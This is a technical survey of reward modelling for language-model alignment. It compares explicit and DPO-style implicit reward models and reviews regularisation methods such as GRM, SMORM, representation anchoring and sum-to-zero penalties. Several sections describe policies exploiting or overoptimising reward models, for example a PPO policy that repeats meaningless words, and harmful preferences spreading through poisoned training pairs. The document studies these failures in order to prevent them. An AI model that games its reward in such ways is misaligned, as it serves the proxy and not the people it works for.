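The proof shows that such a model exists, but gradient descent might not find it. Razin and colleagues therefore trained both kinds of reward model on Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Checking a proposed route is easy, but finding one is a standard hard problem. They used Pythia-1B, a small language model, and 1,000 training networks of ten points each. Each chosen response was a Hamiltonian cycle, and each rejected response was an ordering of the points that didn't form one.

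On 200 new networks, the implicit model ranked 99.3% of pairs correctly and the explicit model 98.0%. Yet the implicit model failed to write a correct cycle for any of the training or test networks. Difficulty writing correct answers may still limit a policy trained with DPO, but it can't explain a gap in ranking accuracy.

### What one training step does to other responses

Razin and colleagues then compared how the two forms learn by calculating how a single training step on one preference pair changes the reward of another response. To keep the mathematics manageable, they froze the hidden states. In the explicit model, the step then changes only the linear head u, and in the implicit model, it changes only the final layer, which converts hidden states into token probabilities.

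Let h⁺ and h⁻ be the hidden states for the chosen and rejected responses, η the learning rate, and g = σ(r(x, y⁻) − r(x, y⁺)) the probability that the model currently gives to the wrong order. For an explicit model, a gradient step adds ηg(h⁺ − h⁻) to u. The reward of another response with hidden state h̄ therefore changes by

Δr = ηg ⟨h̄, h⁺ − h⁻⟩

Suppose a prompt asks whether someone agrees with a statement, and labellers chose "yes" over "no". Real hidden states have thousands of entries, but this example uses two. Let the hidden state be (1.0, 0.2) for "yes" and (0.2, 1.0) for "no", so h⁺ − h⁻ is (0.8, −0.8). The word "certainly" means much the same as "yes", so let its hidden state be nearby, at (0.9, 0.3). Its reward rises by ηg × (0.72 − 0.24), or 0.48ηg. The reward for "yes" rises by 0.64ηg, so "certainly" gets three-quarters of that increase even though it was absent from the training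 pair.

The formula for an implicit model is longer because every token contributes to the reward:

Δr ≈ ηgβ² [Σₖ Σₗ ρₖₗ(y⁺)⟨h̄ₖ, h⁺ₗ⟩ − Σₖ Σₗ ρₖₗ(y⁻)⟨h̄ₖ, h⁻ₗ⟩]

Here k counts the tokens of the other response and l those of the chosen or rejected one, and each hidden state is the one from which the model predicts that token. The explicit formula also compares hidden states, but here each comparison has a weight ρ that depends on the tokens themselves:

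ρ = (1 if the two tokens are identical, otherwise 0) − a − b + c

In this expression, a is the probability of the other response's token in the training response's context, and b is the probability of the training token in the other response's context. To get c, multiply each vocabulary token's probabilities in the two contexts and add up the products.

The weight is always positive for identical tokens but can be negative for different ones. It tends to be most negative when each token would have fitted well in the other's place, as synonyms would.

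Now give the implicit model the same question with one-token answers. Say that its current probabilities are 0.4 for "yes", 0.4 for "certainly" and 0.1 for "no", with many other tokens sharing the last 0.1. The model predicts all the answers from the same prompt, so every hidden state in the formula is the same vector h. The value of c is 0.4² + 0.4² + 0.1², or about 0.33. For "certainly", the weights are

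- ρ(y⁺) = 0 − 0.4 − 0.4 + 0.33 = −0.47
- ρ(y⁻) = 0 − 0.4 − 0.1 + 0.33 = −0.17

Subtracting gives −0.30, so training the model to prefer "yes" lowers the reward for "certainly", which has the same meaning, by 0.30 × ηgβ²‖h‖².

This happens because probabilities must sum to one. The step raises the model's raw score for "yes" and lowers its raw score for "no" by the same amount. Because "yes" is the more probable of the two, this takes probability away from everything else. The table compares the changes for four answers, leaving out the factor ηg for the explicit model and ηgβ²‖h‖² for the implicit one. It adds the answer "nope", which has a hidden state of (0.3, 0.9) in the explicit model and a small share of the leftover probability in the implicit one.

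| Answer | Explicit model | Implicit model |
|---|---|---|
| "yes" (chosen) | +0.64 | +0.70 |
| "certainly" | +0.48 | −0.30 |
| "nope" | −0.48 | −0.30 |
| "no" (rejected) | −0.64 | −1.30 |

The explicit model's step widens the gap between "certainly" and "nope" by 0.96. The implicit model's step leaves the gap unchanged because it changes every token other than "yes" and "no" by −0.30, regardless of the token's meaning.

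### The theorem on unseen tokens

Razin and colleagues proved a general version of this result. Besides freezing the hidden states, they assumed that every training response is one token long, that both forms can rank all the training pairs correctly, and that the learning rate is small enough. The implicit model's reference is the model that training starts from.

Under these assumptions, both forms eventually rank every training pair correctly. But when both responses in a pair are tokens that never appeared as training responses, the implicit model's accuracy stays at exactly 50% throughout training. The final layer has one row of weights for each token, and training changes only the rows for tokens in the training responses. Any two unseen tokens therefore keep the probability ratio they had in the reference model, so their implicit rewards stay equal and the pair counts as a tie.

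The explicit model can do better, but under the theorem this depends on the hidden states. Let u* be the shortest vector that separates every training pair by at least 1 (⟨u*, h⁺ − h⁻⟩ ≥ 1). After enough training, the explicit model correctly ranks every unseen pair that u* ranks correctly. If the base model gives "yes" and "certainly" similar hidden states, u* will probably rank both correctly. The theorem gives no guarantee when the hidden states don't reflect the relevant difference.

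One-token answers differ greatly from real responses, which share many common words. Razin and colleagues contrast their theorem with earlier work by Im and Li. Under similar conditions, Im and Li proved that implicit models can generalise well to new prompts when the responses stay the same, so the weakness is specific to responses with new wording.

Longer responses can also turn the tie into a reversal. Suppose agreement and disagreement follow different opening phrases. The hidden state just before "certainly" might then closely resemble the one before "yes" and have nothing in common with the one before "no". In that case, the rejected response contributes nothing to the change in "certainly" under the implicit formula, and "certainly" falls by 0.47. If "no" and "nope" each have a probability of 0.4 after the opening phrase for disagreement, the same calculation shows "nope" rising by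 0.47. Training on "yes" over "no" would then push "nope" above "certainly".

### Paraphrases, translations and new subjects

Razin and colleagues found that reversal when they trained real models, this time updating all the weights. They took statements from a collection of personality questions and wrote four responses that agree, such as "In my view, the answer is yes", and four that disagree, such as "My judgement: no". They then tested the reward models on rewordings, such as "My response would be absolutely" against "I lean toward nope".

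The explicit and implicit models both ranked the original responses perfectly, on new statements as well as old. On the reworded responses, the explicit models scored 100% and the implicit models about 2%. A model that had learned nothing about the new wording would score about 50%, so training had taught the implicit models to rank the reworded responses backwards.

The effect is milder with ordinary preference data. Razin and colleagues trained both types of reward model from each of six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, using either 2,000 pairs from UltraFeedback or 1,000 from RewardMATH, a collection of correct and incorrect maths solutions. They used GPT-4.1 to paraphrase the UltraFeedback test responses or translate them into French and Spanish. The table gives the average accuracy over the six base models.

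| Training data | Test pairs | Shift | Explicit (%) | Implicit (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | UltraFeedback | None | 75.2 | 64.6 |
| UltraFeedback | UltraFeedback, paraphrased | Token-level | 68.7 | 57.9 |
| UltraFeedback | UltraFeedback, in French | Token-level | 64.5 | 61.6 |
| UltraFeedback | UltraFeedback, in Spanish | Token-level | 66.2 | 61.2 |
| UltraFeedback | RewardBench maths | Domain | 51.3 | 73.7 |
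| UltraFeedback | RewardMATH | Domain | 59.4 | 59.3 |
| UltraFeedback | RewardBench code | Domain | 75.4 | 83.0 |
| RewardMATH | RewardMATH | None | 97.1 | 97.2 |
| RewardMATH | RewardBench maths | Token-level | 98.8 | 51.5 |
| RewardMATH | UltraFeedback, all four versions | Domain | 48.1 | 46.1 |
| RewardMATH | RewardBench code | Domain | 60.4 | 74.0 |

After UltraFeedback training, the explicit models averaged 66.5% under token-level shift and the implicit models 60.2%. Under domain shift, the implicit models did better, with 72.0% against 62.1%. The largest gap was in the maths results, where implicit models trained on one set of solutions scored 97.2% on more solutions of the same kind but 51.5% on another set, on which the explicit models scored 98.8%.

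The implicit models also trailed by more than 10 points on new UltraFeedback pairs, which involve no deliberate shift. Razin and colleagues suggest that these pairs act like a mild token-level shift, because they resemble the training pairs but use different words. The gap may be unusually large here because the training sets were small and both kinds of model had practically memorised them, with over 99% training accuracy. When Lin and colleagues trained on far more UltraFeedback data, the average gap on familiar pairs was less than 2 points.

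Other differences between the two forms might have explained the results, so Razin and colleagues tested two of them with Llama-3.1-8B. An implicit reward uses the hidden state at every token, while an explicit reward uses only the last one. The results changed little when they gave the explicit model the average of all the response's hidden states, or when they removed the reference model from the implicit reward.

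The generative model described earlier, whose reward is the probability of the token "Yes", helps to locate the cause. Like an implicit model, it has no separate head, but it predicts a verdict rather than the response's own words. After UltraFeedback training, it scored 66.6% under token-level shift, almost the same as the explicit models. Implicit models therefore do worse because they score a response by the probability of its wording, not because they use the language model's own output layer.

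### Why the results on new subjects disagree

The domain-shift result seems to conflict with the earlier comparison, in which explicit models nearly always did better on unfamiliar data. Part of the explanation is that Lin and colleagues mixed several kinds of shift, and none of the test sets in their main experiments isolated maths or code. Moving from one chat dataset to another changes the prompts and the models that wrote the responses, but many of the questions are of a similar kind. Such a change resembles rewording, where explicit models have the advantage.

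However, they also tested Gemma-2B on RewardBench, whose reasoning category consists of maths and code. After training on UltraFeedback, the explicit model scored 83.0% in that category and the implicit model 71.7%. Razin and colleagues trained on the same dataset and got the opposite result. Their RewardBench maths and code scores average 63.4% for explicit models and 78.4% for implicit ones. Mixed shifts can't explain this conflict, because the test category is the same.

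The amount of training data might explain the difference. Lin and colleagues used around 100,000 UltraFeedback pairs, while Razin and colleagues used 2,000. The other training sets in the earlier study fit the same pattern. After training on Chatbot Arena, the smallest of the three with 22,000 pairs, the implicit model led on reasoning by 73.6% to 62.0%. After training on HH-RLHF, with 115,000 pairs, the explicit model led by 70.3% to 65.0%.

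Across these four cases, the implicit scores range from 65% to 78% and the explicit scores from 62% to 83%. An explicit model may need more preference data before its rankings carry over to maths and code. The evidence is only suggestive, because the studies also use different base models and training settings, and the three datasets differ in much more than size.

RewardBench's maths test is another reason for caution, because a reward model can score well on it by favouring brevity. According to *AceMath* (2024), people wrote the correct solutions and GPT-4 wrote the incorrect ones, and the human solutions are typically shorter and less detailed. *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) also reports that the correct solutions consistently have fewer steps.

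In RewardMATH, GPT-4 rewrote the correct solutions, which removes much of this cue, and the two forms tied at 59%. The implicit models' 22-point lead on RewardBench maths may therefore come more from style than from mathematical ability. Their lead on code is better evidence because it appeared after both kinds of training (7.6 and 13.6 points). But both figures come from the same 200 test pairs, and Razin and colleagues do not establish why implicit models do better on code.

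### Later evidence and attempted repairs

More recent results also suggest that implicit models are weak at judging how well a response fits its prompt. On Zhou and Li's benchmark, where the best response depends on what the user asked for, the explicit model Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B ranked 64.7% of pairs correctly, while the implicit reward from the DPO-trained Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B ranked 55.4% correctly. Their accuracy at picking the best of four responses was 42.1% and 31.1%, respectively. This comparison is less controlled than the earlier ones because these are finished public models whose training may have differed in other ways.

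Better generalisation is a drawback when the preferences in the training data are bad. In *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, Puri and Prakash (2026) further trained two leading explicit reward models on 1,000 pairs in which the chosen response gave harmful medical or financial advice. The reward models then favoured the harmful response in at least 87% of 799 test pairs covering eight kinds of advice, including law, careers and home safety. After DPO training on the same data, the corresponding language models favoured it in 67% to 71% of pairs for Llama and about 30% for Qwen.

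The damage showed up only slightly on RewardBench 2, a standard benchmark. The harmful Llama-based reward models lost only about 5 points and still scored higher than the unmodified Qwen-based one.

The comparison with DPO has two weaknesses. Puri and Prakash scored the DPO models by average log-probability per token, without subtracting the reference model's, so they didn't measure the implicit reward. The original language models already favoured the harmful response in 22% to 25% of pairs by that measure. Also, unlike the language models, the explicit models had already had extensive reward training. The result fits the theory that explicit models generalise better to wording unlike their training data, but it doesn't isolate the cause.

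*Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) gives a different explanation for why implicit rewards go wrong. A language model with limited flexibility can express only some reward functions, and DPO selects the one that best fits the training comparisons. In the paper's example, three responses have true rewards of 1, 2 and 0, but the policy has one adjustable parameter and can express only rewards close to (α, −α, 0).

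If most of the comparisons are between the first and third responses, training makes α positive, because the first usually wins. A positive α puts the second response last, although it is the best. The implicit reward ranks it wrongly because of which pairs the developers collected, even if every label is correct. An explicit model with too few adjustable weights could make a similar error, so this is a reason to worry about limited flexibility in general as well as about DPO.

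Researchers have proposed several repairs. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, describe a method called IPO that replaces the usual loss with

loss = (r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) − ½)²

where r is the implicit reward. The ordinary loss keeps falling as the gap between the two rewards grows, so training can go on widening it indefinitely. IPO penalises gaps that exceed ½ as well as gaps that fall short of it, which limits overfitting. Another method, VPO, penalises the policy for moving away from a trusted set of responses.

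With both of these, the reward still depends on the probability of particular words. They limit how far training can push the rewards, which may reduce the damage without making "certainly" rise along with "yes". Xiao and colleagues also note that methods for protecting a reward model's hidden states, such as continuing to train it on text generation, have mostly been developed for explicit models, and that versions for implicit models are underexplored.

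### Which form to use

An explicit reward model is the safer default for scoring a policy during reinforcement learning. Most of the text it scores will be new wording on familiar subjects, where its advantage over an implicit model is best established, and in the iterative training experiment the policy benefited too. Explicit models also produced larger gaps between rewards relative to their overall spread, which can help reinforcement learning.

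An implicit reward model is most justified when a DPO-trained model already exists, preference pairs are scarce, and the responses to be ranked are in a new field, particularly code. Before choosing, a developer in that position can score a few hundred labelled pairs from the new field with both kinds of model. It also helps to paraphrase both responses in some familiar pairs, because an implicit model that relies on particular words will rank the paraphrased pairs less accurately, or even reverse its rankings.

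If the preference data comes from an unvetted source, the explicit model needs closer inspection than the implicit one. Its tests should include subjects absent from the data, since a harmful preference can spread to them while the benchmark average barely changes.

An explicit head doesn't make a reward model robust by itself. When Razin and colleagues paraphrased the UltraFeedback responses, their explicit models lost 6.5 points of accuracy and their implicit models lost 6.7. The explicit models were more accurate on the paraphrases because they had been more accurate on the original responses.

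## Regularising hidden states during training

An explicit reward model can rank new wording correctly only if the underlying language model produces similar hidden states for texts that deserve similar rewards. Pretraining creates many of these similarities, but reward training can destroy them. Regularisation adds a loss term to discourage this.

### How a new reward head distorts pretrained features

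The reward head u starts as a vector of random numbers, while the network beneath it has already learned from a vast amount of text. Training adjusts both at once. For one preference pair, the gradient pushes the two hidden states in opposite directions along the head:

change in h⁺ ∝ g·u, and change in h⁻ ∝ −g·u

As before, g is the probability that the model assigns to the wrong order. The two rewards are nearly equal at first, so g starts at about 0.5 and shrinks only as the model learns to rank the pair. The early updates are therefore large and push the hidden states in a random direction.

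In the earlier example, "yes" has the hidden state (1.0, 0.2) and "no" has (0.2, 1.0), so the direction that separates them is (0.8, −0.8). If the random head is (0.6, 0.8), the rewards are 0.76 and 0.92, and the model wrongly ranks "no" higher. The gradient update then increases both entries for "yes" and decreases both for "no". This helps to correct the ranking, but it does so by lengthening the "yes" vector and shortening the "no" vector, which has nothing to do with agreement.

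Training changes hidden states through weights that affect every text. Hidden states for text like the training pairs shift most, and those for unfamiliar text may shift less or in other directions. A head fitted to the shifted states can then score unfamiliar text wrongly. Kumar and colleagues showed in 2022, in theory and on image tasks, that fine-tuning with a random head can distort pretrained features in this way and reduce accuracy out of distribution.

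The simplest precaution is to freeze the network and train only the head. *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs* (Yang, Ding and colleagues, 2024) compared this with ordinary fine-tuning, using Gemma-2B and Unified-Feedback, a large collection of preference pairs. The table shows accuracy on HHH-Alignment, a separate test of whether a model prefers helpful, honest and harmless responses. The last column is for GRM, the paper's own method.

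| Training pairs | Frozen network (%) | Ordinary fine-tuning (%) | GRM (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 68.8 | 65.1 | 71.9 |
| 40,000 | 68.6 | 70.3 | 78.7 |
| 400,000 | 66.4 | 73.4 | 79.8 |

Freezing did worst with 40,000 pairs or more. Pretrained features alone aren't enough to predict preferences, and extra data can't help much when only the head is trained. With 8,000 pairs, ordinary fine-tuning did worst, as the distortion theory predicts. But HHH-Alignment has only about 220 pairs, so the frozen model's 3.7-point lead over fine-tuning could easily be luck, and the two tied on MT-Bench, a second unfamiliar test. On familiar pairs, the frozen model was behind at every size.

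### Two heads on the same hidden states

GRM, short for Generalizable Reward Model, fine-tunes the network but limits the distortion. GRM keeps the base model's next-token layer as a language-model head and adds a reward head beside it, so that both read the same hidden states. Training minimises

loss = (1 − α) · reward loss + α · text-generation loss

The reward loss is the usual Bradley-Terry loss. The text-generation loss stays low only if the hidden states remain useful for writing text. The text-generation loss has a weight α of 0.01 by default, or 0.001 in a variant whose reward head is a single vector instead of a small two-layer network. GRM uses only the reward head to score a response, so it takes about as much compute to run as an ordinary reward model.

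Yang and colleagues tested three text-generation losses, where π is the distribution given by the language-model head:

- **DPO:** −ln σ(β ln[π(y⁺|x)/π_ref(y⁺|x)] − β ln[π(y⁻|x)/π_ref(y⁻|x)])
- **DPO without a reference:** −ln σ(β ln π(y⁺|x) − β ln π(y⁻|x))
- **SFT (supervised fine-tuning):** −ln σ(β ln π(y⁺|x))

The DPO loss trains an implicit reward model alongside the explicit one, but only to shape the hidden states. Dropping DPO's reference model saves memory. The SFT loss makes the chosen response more probable, and it needs even fewer resources because it uses only that response.

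Ordinary supervised fine-tuning uses −ln π(y⁺|x), without the σ or the β. GRM's version is about β times this loss for long responses, because their probability is so small that z = −β ln π(y⁺|x) is large, and −ln σ(−z) is almost exactly z for large z. With β at 0.1, GRM's default weight of 0.01 is therefore equivalent to a weight of about 0.001 on the ordinary loss. This was also the better of the two weights that Yang and colleagues tried with the ordinary loss.

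### From an adversarial policy to a text-generation loss

The theory behind GRM starts with a policy that tries to exploit the reward model. The reward model is trained to minimise

reward loss + γ · max over π of {average of r(x, y) under π − β · KL(π, π_ref)}

The second term is the highest reward that any policy can get from the reward model after the KL penalty is subtracted. Reducing this term discourages high rewards for responses that no labeller has endorsed.

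The derivation of DPO already supplies the best policy against a given reward, π*. Putting it into the second term reduces the maximum to the average of β ln Z(x), where Z(x) is the factor that makes the probabilities sum to one. Calculating Z(x) would require a sum over all possible responses, but rearranging the formula for π* gives

β ln Z(x) = r(x, y) − β ln[π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)]

for any response y. The next step is to average this over the chosen responses in the training data, on the assumption that their rewards average zero. Only the second part is left, and it is the ordinary SFT loss for π*, multiplied by β, plus a constant that training can't change. The DPO loss comes from rewriting part of the reward loss in terms of π* in the same way.

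The zero-average assumption fixes the additive constant that Bradley-Terry rewards leave arbitrary. Without this assumption, training could reduce the exploitable reward without limit by subtracting an ever larger constant from every score, which would leave all the rankings unchanged.

Up to this point, the reward completely determines π*. GRM weakens this dependence by replacing π* with the language-model head, which shares the reward head's hidden states but has its own output weights. This avoids calculating Z(x), but the head's most probable responses need not be the ones that would exploit the reward. The derivation therefore motivates the loss but does not prove that GRM resists an adversarial policy.

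Two further experiments suggest that GRM works mainly by preserving the ability to predict text. In the first, Yang and colleagues followed the derivation more closely by adding a term that directly raised the rewards of chosen responses, leaving out Z(x). With 40,000 training pairs, this lowered the average RewardBench score from 64.5% to 63.2%, while GRM raised it to 69.5%. In the second, they calculated the text-generation loss on web pages, books and scientific papers instead of on the chosen responses. With 400,000 pairs, accuracy on HHH-Alignment was 79.2%, close to GRM's 79.8%. With 40,000 pairs, accuracy was 74.5% using the general text and 78.7% using the chosen responses, so data close to the task helped more when preference data was scarce.

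### How much GRM improves ranking accuracy

The main comparison used Gemma-2B and included an ensemble, which averages the scores of three separately trained reward models. It also included label smoothing, which aims to reduce overconfidence by treating each label as 90% certain. The table gives accuracy on held-out Unified-Feedback pairs and on the two unfamiliar test sets. MT-Bench consists of human judgements of chat responses.

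| Method | Training pairs | Familiar pairs (%) | HHH-Alignment (%) | MT-Bench (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 400,000 | 72.1 | 73.4 | 71.2 |
| Label smoothing | 400,000 | 71.5 | 72.1 | 71.2 |
| Ensemble of three | 400,000 | 72.8 | 76.8 | 73.7 |
| GRM with DPO | 400,000 | 73.8 | 79.2 | 73.4 |
| GRM with SFT | 400,000 | 73.2 | 79.8 | 73.4 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 40,000 | 68.8 | 70.3 | 69.1 |
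| Label smoothing | 40,000 | 68.5 | 68.8 | 71.9 |
| Ensemble of three | 40,000 | 69.9 | 72.2 | 71.1 |
| GRM with DPO | 40,000 | 70.2 | 71.6 | 71.3 |
| GRM with SFT | 40,000 | 71.5 | 78.7 | 73.0 |

With 400,000 training pairs, GRM with SFT gained 1.1 points on familiar pairs, 6.4 on HHH-Alignment and 2.2 on MT-Bench. The choice of text-generation loss made little difference at that size, but SFT was clearly the best with 40,000 pairs. With the larger training set, the ensemble scored slightly higher on MT-Bench but took three times as much compute to train.

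GRM's largest gain was on RewardBench. With Mistral-7B and 40,000 pairs, its single-vector version raised the average from 68.2% to 78.3%. About 60% of that improvement came from the reasoning category, where accuracy rose from 57.9% to 82.5%. Accuracy in this category depends heavily on the training method. With the same base model and data, label smoothing alone raised it to 79.7%, while a loss that requires wider gaps between rewards lowered it to 43.6%. Some of these swings may reflect changes in style preference, because the correct maths solutions in RewardBench tend to be shorter than the wrong ones. On safety, which doesn't have this flaw, GRM improved accuracy from 74.7% to 81.5%.

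With Gemma-2B and 400,000 pairs, label smoothing scored 77.4% on reasoning, compared with 69.3% for the single-vector version of GRM and 65.2% for the standard version, which was no better than ordinary fine-tuning.

Most of these runs used LoRA, which keeps the network's weights fixed and trains small matrices added to them. In one larger test, Yang and colleagues updated all the weights of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. GRM scored 87.0% on RewardBench, while a public reward model with the same base model and training data scored 84.7%.

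### Selecting responses and training a policy

Better rankings are useful only if they stay accurate when developers optimise against them. Yang and colleagues tested this with a synthetic gold reward, as Gao and colleagues had done. The gold model, a 7-billion-parameter reward model trained on all of Unified-Feedback, labelled 20,000 pairs for training the proxy reward models.

The best-of-n experiments increased n from 1 to 405, where the KL divergence is about 5. With the Mistral-7B proxies, the average gold score of the selected responses rose by about 1.5 for GRM and 0.5 for the ordinary reward model. For some of the other methods, the gold score levelled off or declined once the KL divergence passed 4, although the proxy score kept rising.

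PPO training was a harder test, especially because Yang and colleagues set the KL penalty to zero. The gold scores of policies trained against the other reward models began to fall early. One ensemble, which used the lowest of its three scores as the reward, led the policy to repeat meaningless words. With GRM, the gold score rose along with the proxy reward. GPT-4o compared the final policies on 100 prompts. With 2-billion-parameter reward models, it preferred the policy trained with GRM in 68% of cases and the one trained with an ordinary reward model in 27%. With 7-billion-parameter reward models, the figures were 73% and 21%.

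In the last test, 25% of the labels were randomly reversed. Even when one response is obviously better, the reward model should then predict a 75% chance that it is labelled the winner, which corresponds to a reward difference of ln 3, or about 1.1. A model that learns much larger differences has started to memorise the errors. The other methods overoptimised more severely than before, while GRM's gold score still peaked above 1.0 and did not fall much afterwards.

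These tests favour GRM in three ways. The prompts came from the same collection as the reward model's training data, so the tests involved response shift but very little prompt shift. The gold model and the larger proxies were both built on Mistral-7B, so the gold score could miss errors that they share. Finally, the label errors were random, and random errors are easier to average out than real disagreements, which tend to concentrate on particular kinds of pairs.

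### What other researchers found when they tested GRM

In *GRAM*, Wang, Gan and colleagues (2025) compared their generative reward model with a baseline that used GRM's SFT loss. They also trained on 400,000 pairs from Unified-Feedback, but with two Llama 3 models as the base. Their frozen baseline fixes only some of the network's weights.

| Base model | Method | Familiar pairs (%) | RewardBench (%) | HHH-Alignment (%) |
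|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Ordinary fine-tuning | 69.3 | 74.1 | 76.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Partly frozen | 66.6 | 74.9 | 77.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | GRM's SFT loss | 72.7 | 77.4 | 79.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Ordinary fine-tuning | 68.3 | 72.8 | 76.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Partly frozen | 63.0 | 70.5 | 67.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | GRM's SFT loss | 65.6 | 71.2 | 72.4 |

The SFT loss improved the larger model on all three tests but worsened the smaller one on all three. GRM had helped Gemma-2B, which is even smaller, so model size alone doesn't explain the difference. Wang and colleagues conclude that the effect depends on the base model. Their generative model reached 85.1% on RewardBench with the 8-billion-parameter base, well above either explicit version.

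Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, added prompt shift to the best-of-n and PPO experiments. They trained Gemma-2B reward models on the Skywork collection of 80,000 preference pairs, but took the prompts for selection and policy training from Unified-Feedback. GRM still raised the gold score during PPO, but in best-of-n selection its gold score fell as n increased, which Yang and colleagues hadn't seen with familiar prompts. Zhang and colleagues also found GRM's training unstable and sensitive to the weight α, since learning preferences and generating text can pull the hidden states in different directions. Although they were testing GRM as a rival to their own method, the result on new prompts is a reason not to assume that GRM prevents overoptimisation in general.

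### Learning separate qualities alongside the preference

The alternative that Zhang and colleagues propose uses another task to shape the hidden states. Some datasets rate each response on several qualities, such as helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. Their model, SMORM, has one head that learns from preference pairs and another that predicts these ratings:

loss = −ln σ(⟨u, h⁺ − h⁻⟩) + ‖Wh − a‖²

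Here a is the list of ratings for a response, and W is the second head, with one row of weights for each quality. The loss averages each term over its own dataset, and the two datasets can contain different responses. Training the hidden states to predict several qualities is meant to make it harder for a policy to earn a high reward through one superficial feature.

In the experiments with shifted prompts, SMORM achieved higher gold scores than GRM and the other baselines in both best-of-n selection and PPO. It did about equally well whether the reward came from the preference head alone or from both heads, so the benefit seems to come from training the two heads together. Averaging two separately trained models worked well in PPO, but in best-of-n selection it did worse than an ordinary reward model because one of the two, the ratings model, was weak.

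A theorem in the paper is meant to explain why the preference head is enough. Under certain conditions, including a positive correlation between ratings and preferences, it shows that

average predicted rating ≥ c · preference reward − ε

for some constants c and ε. If ε is small and c is positive, a response can't earn a high preference reward while having poor predicted ratings. But the theorem also assumes that the hidden states have bounded length, which bounds both scores, so the inequality always holds for a large enough ε. It offers real protection only if ε is small compared with the spread of the scores, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that. The experiments are stronger evidence, although they used a single small base model and a synthetic gold reward.

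SMORM needs some rated responses, which are harder to collect than preferences. Zhang and colleagues took theirs from HelpSteer2, keeping only responses that also appeared in the preference data.

### Anchoring hidden states to a frozen copy

GRM allows the hidden states to change as long as they still predict text well. Representation anchoring penalises every change directly. Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, keep a frozen copy of the pretrained model during training and measure how far each response's hidden states have moved from it:

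D(x, y) = (1/(dT)) · Σₜ ‖hₜ − hₜ(frozen)‖²

The sum runs over the T tokens of the response, and d is the number of entries in each hidden state. Prompt tokens don't count. The loss for a pair of responses is

loss = preference loss + λ[D(x, y₁) + D(x, y₂)]

The main version applies the penalty, with λ set to 0.0001, to the last layer, whose output feeds the reward head. In one typical run, the extra pass through the frozen copy increased training time by 14%. Developers can discard the copy after training.

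Le and colleagues tested anchoring on weak-to-strong learning, in which a strong model learns from a weaker model's labels. This imitates a future in which people have to supervise AI systems more capable than they are. They trained a small reward model on half of a dataset and used it to label the other half. The preference loss was −q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p), where q is the small model's probability that the first response is better and p is the strong model's.

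They trained on one dataset at a time and tested on others that measured the same broad quality. They used three datasets for helpfulness, three for harmlessness, and two pairs of models from the Llama and Qwen families. This gave 12 tests on familiar data and 24 on unfamiliar data. The datasets differed in their prompts, response styles and labelling rules, so the tests mixed several kinds of shift.

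Anchoring improved on plain weak-to-strong training in about three-quarters of the unfamiliar tests. In the best case, it raised the accuracy of the Llama model trained on HelpSteer3 from 54.4% to 61.2% on Anthropic's helpfulness data. With the same training and test data, it lowered the Qwen model's accuracy from 59.4% to 56.8%, below that of the weak teacher. Neither a different λ nor a different layer fixed this.

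Anchoring gave a modest gain on average. Le and colleagues compared every student with a strong model trained on correct labels from the test dataset. On unfamiliar data, the plain student was 6.4 points behind this model and the anchored student was 5.5 points behind. A strong model trained on correct labels from the original dataset was 5.2 points behind. Anchoring therefore nearly made up for the errors in the weak labels, but most of the loss from changing datasets remained. The models trained on correct labels weren't anchored, so the experiment doesn't show how much anchoring would help with ordinary human labels.

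Anchoring might work simply because it reduces how much the model changes. To test this, Le and colleagues compared it with four other restraints, using the Llama model trained on HelpSteer3. The table shows how many points each student scored above its weak teacher.

| Method | HelpSteer3, familiar | Anthropic Helpful, unfamiliar | UltraFeedback, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restraint | 1.7 | 1.5 | 4.8 |
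| Mixing in 25% of the pretrained weights | 1.4 | 4.1 | 5.3 |
| Lower-rank LoRA | 1.5 | 2.9 | 6.1 |
| Early stopping | 2.5 | 3.8 | 6.3 |
| Penalty on changes to the weights | 2.7 | 4.2 | 9.0 |
| Anchored hidden states | 3.6 | 8.2 | 7.9 |

Every restraint helped on both unfamiliar datasets. Averaged over the two, anchoring added 4.9 points to the unrestrained student's gain, the penalty on weight changes added 3.5, and early stopping, which needs no extra computation, added 1.9. The penalty on weight changes differs from ordinary weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero. *Would I Lie To You?* (2024), which describes an earlier reward head trained on a language model, warns that weight decay can make a pretrained model forget its abilities.

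Two further measurements support the explanation based on hidden states. When Le and colleagues froze the trained networks and fitted a new linear head with correct labels, the anchored network was more accurate on all three datasets, by 0.9 to 4.9 points. They also found that a λ of 0.01 kept the hidden states closer to the frozen copy than in the best model, but made the rankings less accurate.

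Anchoring also improved response selection. The student reward models trained on HelpSteer3 picked the best of four responses to UltraFeedback prompts 45.2% of the time without anchoring and 48.9% with it.

### Keeping the average reward at zero

Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, attribute poor generalisation to the length, or norm, of the hidden states. A reward from a linear head can be written as

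r(x, y) = ‖u‖ · ‖h‖ · cos ψ

where ψ is the angle between the head and the hidden state. In their experiments, the head's norm started near 1 and stayed there. Training therefore widened the gap between the two rewards mainly through the hidden states. The distance between h⁺ and h⁻ grew over the course of training and became more variable. The range of norms also differed between familiar and unfamiliar data, which can give some unfamiliar responses extreme rewards.

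Their remedy, batch-wise sum-to-zero regularisation, adds a penalty for each batch of training pairs:

loss = Bradley-Terry loss + λ · (average of all rewards in the batch)²

Hong and colleagues tested the penalty with six base models from the Llama and Qwen families, using a gold reward model to label UltraFeedback responses. The four kinds of test set paired familiar or new prompts with responses from familiar or new language models. An ordinary reward model's rank agreement with the gold model was 0.705 (1 would be perfect) on new prompts and fell to 0.587 when the responses also came from new models. The penalty gave the best overall results on all four kinds of test set, and its advantage grew with model size.

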